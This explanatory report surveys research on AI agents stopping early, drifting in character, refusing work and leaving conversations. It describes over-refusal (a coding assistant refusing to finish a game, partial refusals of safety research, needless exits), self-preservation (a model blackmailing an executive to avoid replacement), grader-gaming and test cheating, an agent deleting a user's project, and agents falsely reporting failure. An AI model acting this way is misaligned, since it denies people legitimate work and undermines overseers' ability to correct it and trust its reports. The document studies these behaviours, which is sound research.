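*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turned this into a game for current models. Each agent can answer an easy question and keep a reward of 0.35, or give up *k* in reward to discover a danger that threatens another agent. In one version with scripted partners, discovering the danger benefits the agent itself only if its share of the team's reward is greater than 0.35 + *k*. GPT-5.6 Sol followed this rule almost exactly. It never chose to discover the danger when its share was 0.05 below the threshold and always did this when its share was 0.05 above.

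Other models helped at their own expense. Claude Opus 4.8 paid in 46.3 percent of the cases where it stood to lose, and Claude Fable 5 in 97.9 percent, although both answered every test question about the payoffs correctly. Some of their written explanations acknowledged the loss but put protecting the other agent first. So models don't always do less when helping leaves them worse off. But the setting mattered a lot. When its partners were also free to choose, Fable 5 paid in 55.6 percent of cases when the fee was zero and 5.6 percent when it was 0.15.

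Malenfant put the payoffs in the models' instructions, so these results show how models respond to an incentive they can read, not what habits they learned in their original training.

### Reasoning about graders

A model could also learn to think about what a grader will check. Anthropic looked for this in a sample of several hundred thousand transcripts from Opus 4.8's training and found that in about 0.1 percent of episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task. It sometimes chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch, or gave an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong.

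In one transcript from early in training, the model had to add a post to a company's social-media scheduler. The instructions didn't mention a grader, but the model listed what "the grader probably checks", such as whether the post contained a discount code and had no hashtags.

The company also looked for such reasoning when the model didn't write it down. It used an experimental tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions, and sampled 50 points in each of tens of thousands of episodes. In around 5 percent of episodes, the descriptions contained signs that the model was considering a grader, although neither the task nor the model's own text had mentioned one. In 0.5 percent of all episodes, the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to exploit the grader. Anthropic doesn't consider the tool reliable enough for precise estimates, and the 5 percent could be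 too low because the company sampled so few points.

These figures don't show that Opus 4.8 learned to do less. Thinking about a strict grader could make a model more careful, and the checklist for the social-media post mostly repeated what the user had asked for. The same review found that the model retried failed actions many times, which doesn't save effort. Anthropic found no clear cases of such open reasoning in the finished model, which also made fewer misleading claims of success than earlier models.

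Still, Anthropic was concerned that early in training the model seemed to prioritize appearing to succeed over actually succeeding. None of the company's tests specifically measured whether the model behaved well in training just to get a good score, and Anthropic agreed that it should ideally have better measurements of this.

### How far the evidence goes

The experiments show that changing the reward can change when a model stops. Sin et al. and Sarch et al. both made small models more persistent this way, and some of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar tasks. The ReMA work comes closest to showing the opposite effect, because its reasoning agent contributed less after training than before.

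Neither study of early answers shows why the models answer early, because they already did so before the experiments began. Earlier training may have rewarded the habit, or the models may have picked it up by imitating text. A model that Dang and colleagues trained on the openings of long jobs similarly tended to stop too soon.

For large commercial models, the link between training and low effort is inferred from behaviour. Greenblatt observed how Opus 4.5 behaved and inferred which rewards could have produced that behaviour. A length penalty, a badly handled context limit or a lenient grader could each make an agent stop early, so early stopping alone doesn't show which of them was responsible, or whether any was.

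Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one model under different combinations of *q*, *t* and *c*, then giving all the copies the same new tasks, with generous limits and no length penalty. If rewards cause early stopping, the copies trained with lenient graders or tight limits should stop sooner, even though stopping early no longer earns them anything. If all the copies stopped at the same point, that would be evidence against the explanation. So would a model that learned to stop early despite being trained only with strict graders and ample limits, on tasks it could usually finish.

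With the same weights, GPT-5.6 Sol completed far more finance tasks in Codex than in Liu and colleagues' own harness. A habit of stopping that applied equally in every harness would not produce such a gap. Training could have taught the model to stop in response to particular cues, such as a certain way of calling tools, but testing this would require varying those cues as well as the rewards.

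## Changes of character during long sessions

A model's behavior can change during a long session even though its weights are fixed. An agent may start out careful and become careless, strange or gloomy a few hours later. If the provider hasn't changed anything in the meantime, the cause must be the text that has built up during the session, or chance.

### How a session builds on itself

A model writes each reply using everything in its context window. If *s* stands for the opening instructions, *u* for the user's messages and *r* for the model's replies, the third reply is a random draw from a set of probabilities:

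r₃ ~ p(r | s, u₁, r₁, u₂, r₂, u₃)

The weights fix *p*, so the rule is the same on every turn. But by turn 3 the input includes the model's first two replies, and by turn 100 it includes the first 99. An unlucky early draw can therefore affect every later reply.

Suppose the invoice agent writes after 40 files that the rest look routine, without having checked them. That sentence stays in the context window. In the human writing the model learned from, people who call a job routine tend to hurry through the rest of it, so the model may do the same. A gloomy remark can have a similar effect, because people who complain in one paragraph usually keep complaining in the next. As the session gets longer, the original instructions also make up a smaller share of the text.

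### Instructions that lose their hold

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured how quickly a chatbot stops following its system prompt. The researchers had two copies of Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds under different instructions. For example, one copy might be told to answer only in French and the other to sound very happy. To check the French speaker at a given round, the researchers replaced its partner's latest message with a standard question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A short program then estimated the probability that the reply was in French.

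Over 200 conversations, the copies followed their own instructions less and less. They also gradually began to follow their partner's instructions, although they had seen only the messages the partner wrote under those instructions.

Li and colleagues suspected that the drift came from the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token counts towards the next one. In one part of a smaller Llama model, they tracked the share of attention that went to the system prompt. It stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. If length alone had diluted the instructions, the share would have kept falling during replies too. Text from someone else therefore seems to weaken the instructions more than the model's own text does. The researchers treat this explanation as a hypothesis, because they had shown only that attention and obedience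 fell together. Both models are also far behind current ones, so the eight-round result doesn't show how soon a newer model would drift.

### Lost in conversation

Users often reveal what they want bit by bit. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested how models cope with this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. One was a maths problem about a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes and needs 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asked only how long until he was ready, then gave at most one fact per turn. Fifteen models attempted the tasks ten times in each form.

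Scores were 39 percent lower on average in the split version. Rewording explained little of the drop, because models that received the same pieces as a list in one message kept 95 percent of their original score. Scores on each model's good runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16 percent, so the models could often still solve the problem. But the gap between good runs and bad ones (the 10th percentile) more than doubled.

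The models tended to answer before they had all the facts, fill the gaps with guesses, and then rely on their own wrong answers when the real facts arrived. This happened even in two-turn conversations. Setting the randomness in word choice to its minimum didn't prevent it. GPT-4o's gap between good and bad runs was still about 30 points, compared with 2.8 when it received the whole task at once.

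These failures don't fit the definition of disengagement, because the models wrote too much rather than too little and lacked information when they guessed. The type of task also matters. When the researchers had two models translate a document a couple of sentences at a time, scores held up because the models could translate each new pair mostly on its own. Checking 200 separate invoices is more like the translation task than the snowball problem.

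*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agent failures, one of which found that web agents completed 40 to 50 percent of short tasks but fewer than 10 percent when the same tasks came inside a longer history. The information they needed was still in the context window, but the agents had mostly lost track of the goal and got stuck repeating useless steps. This would use up their allowance rather than leave it unused.

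### The assistant axis

Developers train chat models to play a character, the helpful assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a way to measure how far a model has moved away from that character. They instructed three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked the same 240 questions in every role. They recorded each model's internal activity, a long list of numbers computed for each token, as it answered. They subtracted the average activity for the roles from the average for the ordinary assistant, and called the resulting direction the assistant axis. The further a model's activity extends along this axis, the closer the model is to its usual character.

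In Llama, the roles least like the assistant included the procrastinator, and in Qwen the traits least like it included "flippant" and "nonchalant". A model that drifted far enough from that role might therefore act like a procrastinator, although the researchers didn't measure effort.

To see when models drift from their usual character, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models drifted little when they helped with code or writing, but more in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about AI. In the worst cases, drifting models encouraged a distressed user to cut off other people.

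The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, and the model's previous position mattered less. The drift therefore looks more like a reaction to that message than like growing fatigue. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of insider information and gave unethical advice. After the user asked several ordinary how-to questions, its activity returned to the assistant's normal range, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

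The models barely drifted during coding, which is evidence against this kind of drift as a cause of early stopping in coding agents. But 15 turns is a short session, and Greenblatt's problems with Opus 4.6 began after about half a million tokens. Lu and colleagues also tested no frontier models and no models that reasoned before answering.

Anthropic also examines its own models' character, and the automated behaviour audit in one of its system cards covers character traits, uncooperative behaviour and whether the model misleads users. But good results for character wouldn't guarantee that a model finishes its work. In Greenblatt's account, Opus 4.5 kept its calm tone while it made excuses to stop.

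### Agents that closed the business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) ran a longer test, giving agents a simulated vending machine, $500 and a daily fee of $2. The agents had to order goods by email, set prices and arrange restocking, for up to 2,000 messages. Each model played five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with $2,218 on average, although it sold nothing in one run. A person who played once finished with $844.

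That run went wrong when the agent tried to stock goods that hadn't arrived yet. It also mistakenly believed that ten days without a sale would count as failure, and it announced that the business had closed. When the $2 fee kept appearing, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. Whenever the agent sent a message without a tool call, the harness sent back an instruction to continue the mission, but the agent replied that "the business is dead". Its last message, nearly 700 messages later, was blank.

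Other agents broke down in different ways. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its money. An o3-mini agent did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages. It was still trying to move to the next day but kept typing the command in the wrong format. A Gemini 2.0 Flash agent wrote that its business had failed and, about 700 messages later, begged for something else to do. It then noticed the date on an old email, worked out that its goods had arrived, and started selling again.

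Most of the breakdowns began when agents wrongly assumed that goods would be there on the morning of the delivery date, when they might arrive later that day. The agents were acting on this false belief, although they looked disengaged because they stopped trading with money, tools and time left. Correcting the belief was enough to restart one of them.

Backlund and Petersson also checked whether agents broke down when their memory filled up. The harness showed each agent only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, so the memory was full once the history reached that length.

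| Model | Average day sales stopped | Average day memory was full |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

Across nine models, the correlation between the date an agent's memory filled and the date it stopped selling was only 0.167. Nine averages are too few to rule out a link, since the true correlation could still be as high as 0.75. But Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory filled, while Haiku stopped 24 days before, so a full memory can't be the whole explanation. The agents also never came near the limits of their context windows, because their memory was capped far below the 100,000 tokens or more that these models could accept.

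All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier. *AutoVend* (2026) describes a harder successor, Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year, and a version in which several agents compete. Newer agents can keep going for longer. In Liu and colleagues' study, for example, Grok 4.6 made far more tool calls during its booking job than the 2,000 messages allowed here.

### Messages that sound like despair

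In August 2025, Business Insider reported that Google was working on a fix for Gemini's "I am a failure" comments. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) cite this report in *Gemma Needs Help*, along with another in which Gemini deleted a user's whole project after an apparent crisis of self-worth. They tried to reproduce the behaviour, mostly by giving models number puzzles with no solution and rejecting every answer.

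A second model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. Google's open model Gemma 3 27B scored 5 or higher in over 70 percent of the eight-turn conversations. Its average rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, and some replies became rows of sad faces. Gemini 2.5 Flash apologised for its "astounding inability" to solve a puzzle. Models from other families, including Claude, GPT and Grok, scored 5 or higher in fewer than 1 percent of conversations.

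The repeated rejections triggered the behaviour, but Gemma's training made it more likely. The researchers found that Gemma, Qwen and OLMo (an open model from the research institute Ai2) expressed similar amounts of frustration before the later stage of training that turns models into assistants. That stage made Qwen and OLMo express less frustration and Gemma express more.

Soligo and colleagues first tried telling Gemma that it was naturally calm and that proving a puzzle impossible would also be a success. This lowered the average frustration in three-turn conversations from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5 percent of replies still scored 5 or more. Retraining worked much better. They adjusted the model's weights to favour the calm reply in each of 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies. Across all the tests, the share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35 to 0.3 percent, and the model's mathematics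 and reasoning scores did not drop.

But the retrained model still tended to continue a tone already set in the text. When the researchers gave it the first part of a very frustrated reply to continue, 38 percent of its continuations scored 5 or more. No model they tested recovered consistently from such a start.

Messages like "I give up" are weak evidence of low effort here, because the puzzles had no solution and stopping was reasonable. In one case, Gemini Flash went further and wrote that it would no longer respond to messages saying "Wrong" or "Incorrect". Soligo and colleagues suggest that more capable models might hold back effort on frustrating tasks, but they call this speculation.

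### Emotion concepts inside the model

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for what produces such messages in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories in which a character felt one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the matching stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave each emotion a direction, much like the assistant axis.

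In a Claude Code session, the "desperate" direction became more active and the "happy" direction less active when the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient. This is a single example, but it comes from the model in which Cognition had reported "context anxiety".

The researchers then changed the activity directly. They gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. In one, it had to add up a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. The model could cheat by checking whether a few of the numbers were evenly spaced and then using a formula that works only for evenly spaced lists. It did so in 30 percent of normal runs. When the researchers added a small amount of the "desperate" direction, it cheated every time, and when they subtracted the same amount, it never did. Across the seven tasks, cheating rose from about 5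 percent with the most "desperate" activity removed to about 70 percent with the most added. Adding "calm" reduced cheating.

A second experiment put an early version of the model in a fictional company, where it learned that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. The model used blackmail in 22 percent of normal runs, 72 percent of runs with added desperation and none of the runs with added calm.

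These changes made the model more willing to cheat or threaten, which is different from doing less. They may still be relevant to Greenblatt's description of Opus 4.5 as calm in tone but "desperate to exit". In one blackmail run, the "desperate" direction was highly active while the model decided to write an email, which was polite and professional. A calm tone is therefore a poor guide to whether that direction is active. But nobody has published the same measurements for sessions like Greenblatt's.

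The emotion directions also affected which activities the model said it preferred. When choosing between pairs of activities, the model ranked formatting data into tables well below being trusted with something important and well above helping to defraud elderly people. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's ranking, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered it. The experiment measured stated preferences and didn't test whether the model would work less hard at a task it ranked low.

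The experiments show that the emotion directions help to cause behaviour and don't just reflect emotional wording, but they don't show that the model feels anything. A model that learns to predict human writing needs to represent what a desperate person would do next, just as an author does. The same directions also respond to other people's situations. For instance, a message from a user facing eviction activates "desperate" without implying that the model is in trouble. Sofroniew and colleagues also found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity. The directions follow whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, although the model can look back at earlier text. Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms*, a commentary from a Stanford laboratory, calls it debatable whether such findings can teach us about emotion in biological brains.

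### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to repeat the instructions. Laban and Hayashi tried this on four of their tasks, either restating all the facts once at the end or repeating the earlier facts on every turn.

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| As a list of pieces, in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| Piece by piece, with everything restated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |
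| Piece by piece, with earlier pieces repeated each turn | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| Piece by piece, without repetition | 59.1 | 50.4 |

Restating everything at the end recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss. The model then had the same facts as in the one-message list but still scored 14 points lower, presumably because its earlier wrong answers remained in its context window. A fresh session removes those answers, so Laban and Hayashi advise users to ask the model to gather everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new conversation. The summary could carry over an old mistake, as could any memory file the new session loads, so it helps to read the summary before pasting it.

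Li and colleagues compared repeating the system prompt with their own method, which increases the model's attention to the prompt. Their method changes the prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, with *k* between 0 and 1, so a *k* of 0.5 turns a share of 4 percent into 20 percent. Their method worked better early in a conversation, while repetition worked better later but took up space in the context window. Both methods lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge when the researchers applied them strongly.

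Lu and colleagues limited the drift itself. They set a minimum, *τ*, for the model's position on the assistant axis, and changed its internal activity *h* whenever it fell below that:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on the axis. If *τ* is 10, the software adds 3 along the axis when the position is 7 and changes nothing when it is 12. The researchers tested this with 1,100 prompts that told Qwen or Llama to play a character likely to give harmful answers. The adjustment reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. When they replayed the conversations with distressed users, the models suggested contact with other people instead of encouraging isolation.

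Customers of a commercial model can't apply such a limit, because it requires access to the model's internal activity. The limit also might not help an agent that stops early. If the agent is still close to its usual character when it stops, the limit would leave its activity unchanged.

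## Refusing tasks and leaving conversations

AI models sometimes decline work openly. If the invoice agent replies that it will not check the remaining 140 files, the company knows they are unchecked and can give the job to someone else.

The invoice job could produce several kinds of refusal. If a manager asks the agent to change the dates on late invoices, it may refuse because helping with fraud would cause harm. If it won't check an invoice that lists rat poison because of that item, it is turning down a harmless request, which researchers call over-refusal. If it skips only that invoice and checks the other 199, the refusal is partial. The agent could also tell the manager that people should check their own invoices, which would seem to express a preference about the work. If the harness offers an exit tool, the agent could also bail.

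Refusal from apparent preference comes closest to disengagement, because the model can do the work and has no rule against it. A model that refuses to help with fraud is doing what its developers trained it to do, and over-refusal usually means the model has misjudged the request. The reply alone may not show which of these happened, or even whether the model wrote it, since a classifier can block a request before it reaches the model.

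### How refusals spread to harmless requests

Developers usually teach a model to refuse by training it on sample conversations in which an assistant turns down harmful requests. In later training, graders penalise answers that help with harm and reward refusals. This changes the model's weights, so it affects every request that resembles the examples, even superficially. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer process because the question shares a verb with one about how to kill a person.

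*The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) found that models sometimes left a conversation when a user merely asked them to play a role. The paper suggests that the models associate role-play with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions.

Uneven penalties make the problem worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training subtracts 19 points when the model helps with something harmful and 1 point when it refuses something harmless. If *p* is the probability that a request is harmful, refusing costs less on average when:

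1 × (1 − p) < 19 × p

This holds whenever *p* is above 5 percent, so the model would learn to refuse requests that are 90 percent likely to be harmless. Harmless requests also vastly outnumber harmful ones. If 10 out of 10,000 requests are harmful, and the model refuses 9 of those and 1 percent of the rest, about 100 of its 109 refusals will be mistakes.

Anthropic tries to counter this with Claude's constitution, a description of the values it wants the model to have, which it uses in training. When Anthropic tested how well Claude Opus 4.8 followed the constitution, one of the 15 standards was whether the model treated caution as having downsides. The company reports that Opus 4.8 refused far fewer harmless requests than Opus 4.7, but that its refusals tended to be too elaborate.

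Not every user noticed an improvement. Grush (2026), in *I used to love Claude*, reports more resistance from Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 than from Opus 4.7. Grush, who writes fiction, asked Sonnet 5 to help with a story in which aliens deliver lost writings that cast doubt on religious claims. The model refused, and kept refusing after Grush explained that the story was fiction. When Grush entered the same prompts in a new conversation, the model went along with the story.

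A fixed rule against the subject would have produced a refusal both times, so chance must have played a part. The first refusal stayed in the context window while Grush argued, which may have made further refusals more likely. Grush's account is one person's experience, and Anthropic's measurements came mostly from simulated conversations, so it is hard to say which better reflects ordinary use. In a poll attached to the article, 36 percent of 168 readers said Claude had become far too preachy and 39 percent reported no problems, but people with a complaint are more likely to answer such a poll.

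### Refusals of legitimate work

In March 2025, a user of Cursor, an AI code editor, posted on the company's forum that its assistant had stopped after writing about 800 lines of code for a racing game. The assistant told him to write the rest himself so that he would understand it, and warned that generating code for people could make them dependent. The request was harmless, and the product was meant to write code.

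Experienced programmers often tell beginners on internet forums to solve a problem themselves, and a model trained on those forums could give the same advice in the wrong place. So this response may not reflect reluctance to do the work, though it looks that way. The user lost some time, but he knew exactly where the code stopped.

Some Claude models have also hesitated to help with AI safety research. This research often involves deception, attacks or ways around safeguards, so a request for help can look like the misuse that models learn to refuse. In Anthropic's test, each user described their background and project and made a single request for programming help. Opus 4.8 refused less often than any other recent Claude model.

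The UK government's AI Security Institute gave an early version of Opus 4.8 harmless safety research tasks to do as an agent. The model almost never refused a whole task, but it partially refused 14.1 percent of the time. The partial refusal rate was 13.7 percent for Opus 4.7 and 33.3 percent for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the three, so greater ability evidently doesn't eliminate these refusals.

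A partial refusal does little damage if the model's response identifies the part left out, because the researcher can then do that part another way. If the model produces a weaker version without disclosing it, the researcher may draw conclusions from an experiment that wasn't run properly. The institute's percentages don't separate disclosed omissions from undisclosed ones.

### What happens when models can leave

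Ensign and colleagues gave models three ways to leave a conversation to find out how often they would do so. Fish, a co-author, works at Anthropic, and Ensign took part in the company's fellowship programme.

| Means of exit | How it works | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail tool | The model can call a tool that ends the conversation | Cheap, with few false exits | The model may forget the tool in a long conversation |
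| Bail string | The model can write a set phrase to leave | Works without tool support | The phrase can turn up in ordinary replies |
| Bail prompt | An inserted message asks whether the model wants to leave | The system prompt stays the same | The order of the two options affects the answer |

The researchers used a quarter of WildChat, which has 409,938 English conversations from people who received free access to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in exchange for sharing their chats. They also used ShareGPT, which contains 95,000 chats that people had posted online. Three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 2B and GLM-4-32B, each replied to every user message, with the original conversation up to that point as context. If a model took the exit at any point, the whole conversation counted as a bail.

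The models left between 0.28 and 32 percent of the conversations, depending on the model, the means of exit and the dataset. Ensign and colleagues think these figures are too high. They estimate that false exits inflate the bail prompt's results by 22 percent. The models were also continuing conversations that another model had begun, which raised bail rates up to fourfold in a separate test. Dividing by 1.22 and then by 4 gives their corrected range of 0.06 to 7 percent.

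That range is closer to a low estimate than a best guess. Four was the largest distortion the researchers saw, and the 22 percent applies only to the bail prompt. They also couldn't fully explain why models are more likely to leave after reading another model's replies. Models tended to leave after reading GPT-4's frequent reply, "Sorry, but I can't assist with that", but GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies had a similar effect and were much more varied.

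To find out what prompted the exits, the researchers examined all 8,319 WildChat conversations that Qwen left when asked, along with the reasons the model wrote down. Many involved abuse, sexual content or requests for help with harm. Others were harmless and included a message in capital letters, a discussion of writer's block or a description of something disgusting. The collection is also skewed, since 728 conversations were about fish dying from farts and probably came from one person.

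In some cases, Qwen left the conversation after a user correctly pointed out a mistake, writing that it no longer trusted itself to give accurate information. This resembles giving up after a failure more than avoiding harm, and the user would have lost the chance to get the mistake fixed in that conversation. However, the written reasons may not be the real ones, because a model's reports about itself are unreliable.

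### Leaving without refusing

If models left only when they would have refused anyway, an exit would just be another form of refusal. Ensign and colleagues estimate that in 0 to 13 percent of the real conversations, the model left although it wouldn't have refused. With the tool and the string, they couldn't observe this directly, because a model that leaves may write nothing else. They measured refusals separately, without offering an exit, and multiplied two probabilities for each prompt:

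P(bail without refusal) ≈ P(no refusal) × P(bail)

The formula treats bailing and refusing as independent for any given prompt. If a model refuses a certain request half the time and leaves half the time, the formula gives an estimate of 25 percent for leaving without refusing. The true figure could be anywhere from zero, if the model leaves only when it would have refused, to 50 percent, if it leaves only when it would have complied. The estimate is more reliable for requests that the model hardly ever refuses, because almost all exits must then occur without a refusal.

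The effect of jailbreaks is better evidence that refusing and leaving are different behaviours. The researchers placed a successful jailbreak before each prompt in BailBench, a set of 1,630 prompts based on the situations they had found, and tested Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. The models refused less often but tended to leave more often. The estimated share of replies in which the model left without refusing rose from between 0 and 2 percent to as much as 34 percent.

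The researchers also removed the pattern of internal activity associated with refusal from Qwen3-8B. For some altered versions and exit methods, the rate of leaving without refusing rose from 3 percent to as much as 31 percent. With the bail prompt, however, two of the three altered models left less often than before, so refusing and leaving probably still share some causes.

Larger commercial models used the exits too. On BailBench, the median bail rate was 1.7 percent for OpenAI's models, 2.2 percent for Anthropic's and 3.9 percent for open models. These figures don't show how often the models would leave ordinary users, because 1,460 of the prompts ask for something harmful. Each test is also only one message long, so it can't show whether a model becomes more likely to leave as a conversation continues.

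### Are these preferences?

Models' choices often change with how the options are presented, though choices based on a consistent preference should not. Ensign and colleagues found that the wording of the offer to leave affected how often models left, and that changing the means of exit affected which prompts they left. When the researchers moved the bail prompt's instructions into the system prompt, they got a fourth pattern that matched none of the other three.

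They reply that people are inconsistent too, since the wording of a survey question can change their answers, yet we don't conclude that people have no preferences. This is a fair point about consistency, but a person's preferences also show up in what they buy, avoid and complain about, whereas an exit experiment may be the only evidence that a model wants to leave.

Changing the wording mostly affected how often models left conversations, while the kinds of conversation they left stayed the same. A model that tended to leave abusive users, for example, did so under several wordings. It therefore seems reasonable to say that a model has a disposition to leave certain kinds of conversation. A claim such as "this model wants to leave 7 percent of its conversations" goes too far, because the rate depends on both the model and the harness.

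### Claude's ability to end a conversation

Microsoft had already instructed Bing Chat to end conversations that became confrontational. Ensign and colleagues report that users complained it did this too often, and they think Microsoft mainly wanted to avoid controversial replies.

Anthropic had a different reason for letting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations in its consumer chat apps, a feature it added in August 2025. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) says that the company is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status and regards the feature as an easy precaution in case they do. In tests before release, Opus 4 avoided harmful tasks, showed "apparent distress" when users kept seeking harmful content, and tended to end such conversations when it could.

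The model may leave only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to end the chat. It must stay if someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. According to Ensign and colleagues, its instructions in July 2025 also required it to give a clear warning before leaving.

After a model ends a conversation, the user can't add messages to it but can start another at once, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. An abusive user could therefore insult the same model again within seconds. The feature inconveniences ordinary users very little, but it also gives the model little protection, if the model has anything that needs protecting.

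Claude seems to end conversations only rarely. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* describes an attempt to provoke Claude into leaving, but Claude kept talking. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, notes that Anthropic hasn't published figures on how often the feature is used.

Anthropic's data on Opus 4.8 give a rough idea of how often a model might have grounds to leave. The model's tone was negative in 2.6 percent of chat conversations. Of these, 4.1 percent involved users who became insulting after the model made mistakes, and 3.6 percent involved prohibited requests or serious crises. These two groups make up about one in 500 chat conversations, and presumably few of those users persisted long enough to meet the conditions for an exit. Failure at a task accounted for the other 92.3 percent of negative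 conversations, and the feature doesn't let a model leave for that reason.

In October 2026 Anthropic banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, effective 12 November. Goa reports that the company also uses the exit tool to enforce this rule. The ban exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research.

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, rejects the whole approach. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), he argues that AI systems have no feelings or innate preferences, and that one trained to believe in its own welfare could become impossible to control. EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* reports that he would not let Microsoft adopt comparable measures.

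Suleyman also calls Anthropic's reasoning circular, because the company trains Claude on a document that discusses Claude's possible moral status and then treats what Claude says about it as informative. This is a serious problem for evidence based on what a model says about itself. It applies less clearly to the bail study, since the researchers say nobody deliberately trained models to prefer leaving. But the safety training that teaches models to refuse could have produced much of that behaviour as a side effect.

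### Which tasks models choose

If a model consistently chose some harmless tasks over others, it might also put less work into the ones it avoided. Anthropic tested which tasks Opus 4.8 would choose by having it pick between pairs from a set of 3,600. The company ranked the tasks with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. It also rewrote 50 of them to be more harmful, difficult or creative but otherwise unchanged, and measured how each change affected how likely the model was to pick the task.

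Like earlier Claude models, Opus 4.8 strongly avoided harm. Its lowest-ranked tasks included secretly sabotaging a neighbour's sprinklers and making a widow miserable enough to sell her house. Anthropic trains its models to avoid harm, so Suleyman's objection applies here.

The results for difficulty are harder to explain that way. All the models preferred moderately difficult tasks to very easy or very hard ones, but Opus 4.8's preference peaked at a lower difficulty than the others' and fell fastest as tasks got harder. It also showed the weakest preference for inventing something new and for tasks that left it free to decide what to produce. Yet its favourite tasks included debugging a program that failed only on certain days and solving a demanding problem in graph theory, so it didn't simply choose the least work.

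A model that avoids difficult tasks when it has a choice may still do them diligently when it doesn't. Opus 4.8 avoided difficult tasks more than its predecessors but did better in Anthropic's tests of diligence. Those tests were short, however, so they don't show how it behaves on long, hard jobs, and Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't test whether Opus 4.8 consistently acts on its preferences. Greenblatt found that an earlier model, Opus 4.5, skipped the hardest parts of its work.

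Anthropic also asked Opus 4.8 to choose between improvements to its own situation and becoming more helpful to users. The ability to end conversations came near the bottom of the model's list. It stayed low when Anthropic removed the statement that its welfare team was asking, although having a say in future training fell from first place to ninth. Opus 4.8 chose the ability to end conversations considerably more often when it was for another copy of the model. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's welfare assessment of the newer Mythos 5.2 contained few surprises.

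### Is an open exit safer than hidden low effort?

In Russell's example of the 80 files, an open refusal to continue would have been better for the user than a false report that the job was finished. Open refusals also leave a record, so the developer can count them and try to correct them.

Ensign and colleagues speculate that AI systems, like people, are more likely to "act out" in situations that conflict with their preferences. If so, a model with no way to decline might do the work badly or, at worst, secretly hold back. In its constitution, Anthropic similarly asks Claude to be a transparent conscientious objector, which may decline to take part but doesn't undermine human oversight.

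But an exit could also teach agents to leave too soon. In the earlier worked example, a grader accepts unfinished work with probability *q*, and continuing is worth (1 − t)p − c. Suppose training also gives a reward of *e* for openly declining. On jobs the agent can do, working pays better than declining, and declining pays better than pretending to have finished, when:

q < e < (1 − t)p − c

With the strict grader, handing in unfinished work as finished was worth 0.3 (*q*), while continuing was worth 0.67 on the ordinary job and 0.27 on the hard one. If the reward for openly declining (*e*) is 0.4, the agent learns to finish the ordinary job and decline the hard one, which it would otherwise have handed in unfinished. With the lenient grader, *q* was 0.7. The agent would openly decline the hard job only if *e* were above 0.7, but then it would decline the ordinary job too. An exit therefore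 works only if the grader catches most unfinished work.

Unnecessary exits may harm users who don't benefit from them. Someone who corrects a mistake, writes in capitals or brings up an embarrassing medical problem could lose the conversation, and Ensign and colleagues worry that leaving over normal bodily functions could make people feel ashamed. Opus 4.8 agreed with the constitution that being unhelpful isn't automatically safe, but when Anthropic let it edit the document, it usually added that it may decline work that conflicts with its values.

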